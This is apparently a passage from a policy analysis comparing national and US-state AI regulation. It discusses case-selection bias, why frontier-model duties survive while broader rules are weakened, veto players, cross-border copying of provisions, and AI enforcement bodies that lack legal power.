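Choosing cases for their results would distort the picture more than any of this. A study of the EU, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois would find that every jurisdiction kept or added frontier duties, but only two of the 17 in the sample (12%) have them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compares eight major jurisdictions, states that a set picked for variety cannot show how common any approach is. This mistake is especially easy to make with American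 states. State legislatures considered more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. With that many bills, a few demanding laws were likely to pass even if most states did not want them.

With so few cases, one approach is to look for combinations of conditions instead of testing each alone. Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* uses qualitative comparative analysis to do this for American states. It codes each state on its governor's party, its voters' leanings, income, poverty and age, then compares which combinations accompany a lot of AI legislation. Internationally, there would soon be too few cases for this method as conditions are added, because eight yes-or-no conditions allow 256 combinations and only a handful of democracies have ever come close to passing a frontier safety law.

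### Keeping, passing and enforcing

Early adoption and the need for wide agreement both help a law survive, but they don't explain why legislators weaken some duties and keep others. The EU postponed its duties on high-risk systems but left those on frontier models unchanged. Colorado cut back a law on high-risk systems, while California's frontier law came into force on time. In both cases, the weakened rules applied to many local businesses, and the surviving ones applied to a few very large developers. Who bears the cost of compliance therefore explains the pattern better than most of the eight candidate explanations.

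Having adopted rules early does not help a jurisdiction pass a new law, and veto players, who can block a bill, make it harder. Brazil's bill passed one chamber and stalled in the other. The three American states that passed frontier laws all had a Democratic governor and a Democratic legislature, which left few people able to block a bill. Colorado had both too but passed no frontier law, so party control is at most part of the explanation. The states also had advantages that foreign governments lack. The federal government cannot impose tariffs on California, and a developer based there cannot avoid its law by withdrawing a product. Once California had acted, New York could copy much of its text, an example of diffusion by learning that went against the federal government's wishes.

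Copying across borders has been less effective. Schwab and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied address at least three of four subjects (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), often in similar words, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Ideas about AI safety spread widely through summits and shared guidelines, but most places adopted them as recommendations.

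Enforcing an AI law requires expertise and legal power in the same place, and they are rarely found together. Schwab and colleagues count four bodies with enforcement powers among 31 that governments created specifically for AI. The four are the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the Emirates, and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. None of the AI safety institutes in their data can order a company to do anything. Asia Society finds a similar gap between expertise and authority in Washington and Beijing.

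Dependence on the United States probably matters more at this stage than at the others. Leaving an old law in place gives Washington no specific act to punish, whereas fining OpenAI would be a new decision that it could retaliate against. Anton Leicht, an AI policy analyst whom Schwab and colleagues cite, goes further and argues that any enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile for governments that do not host those developers. The Commission's first formal investigations would test his argument. South Korea's delay has a more domestic cause, since Korean employers are pressing for it.
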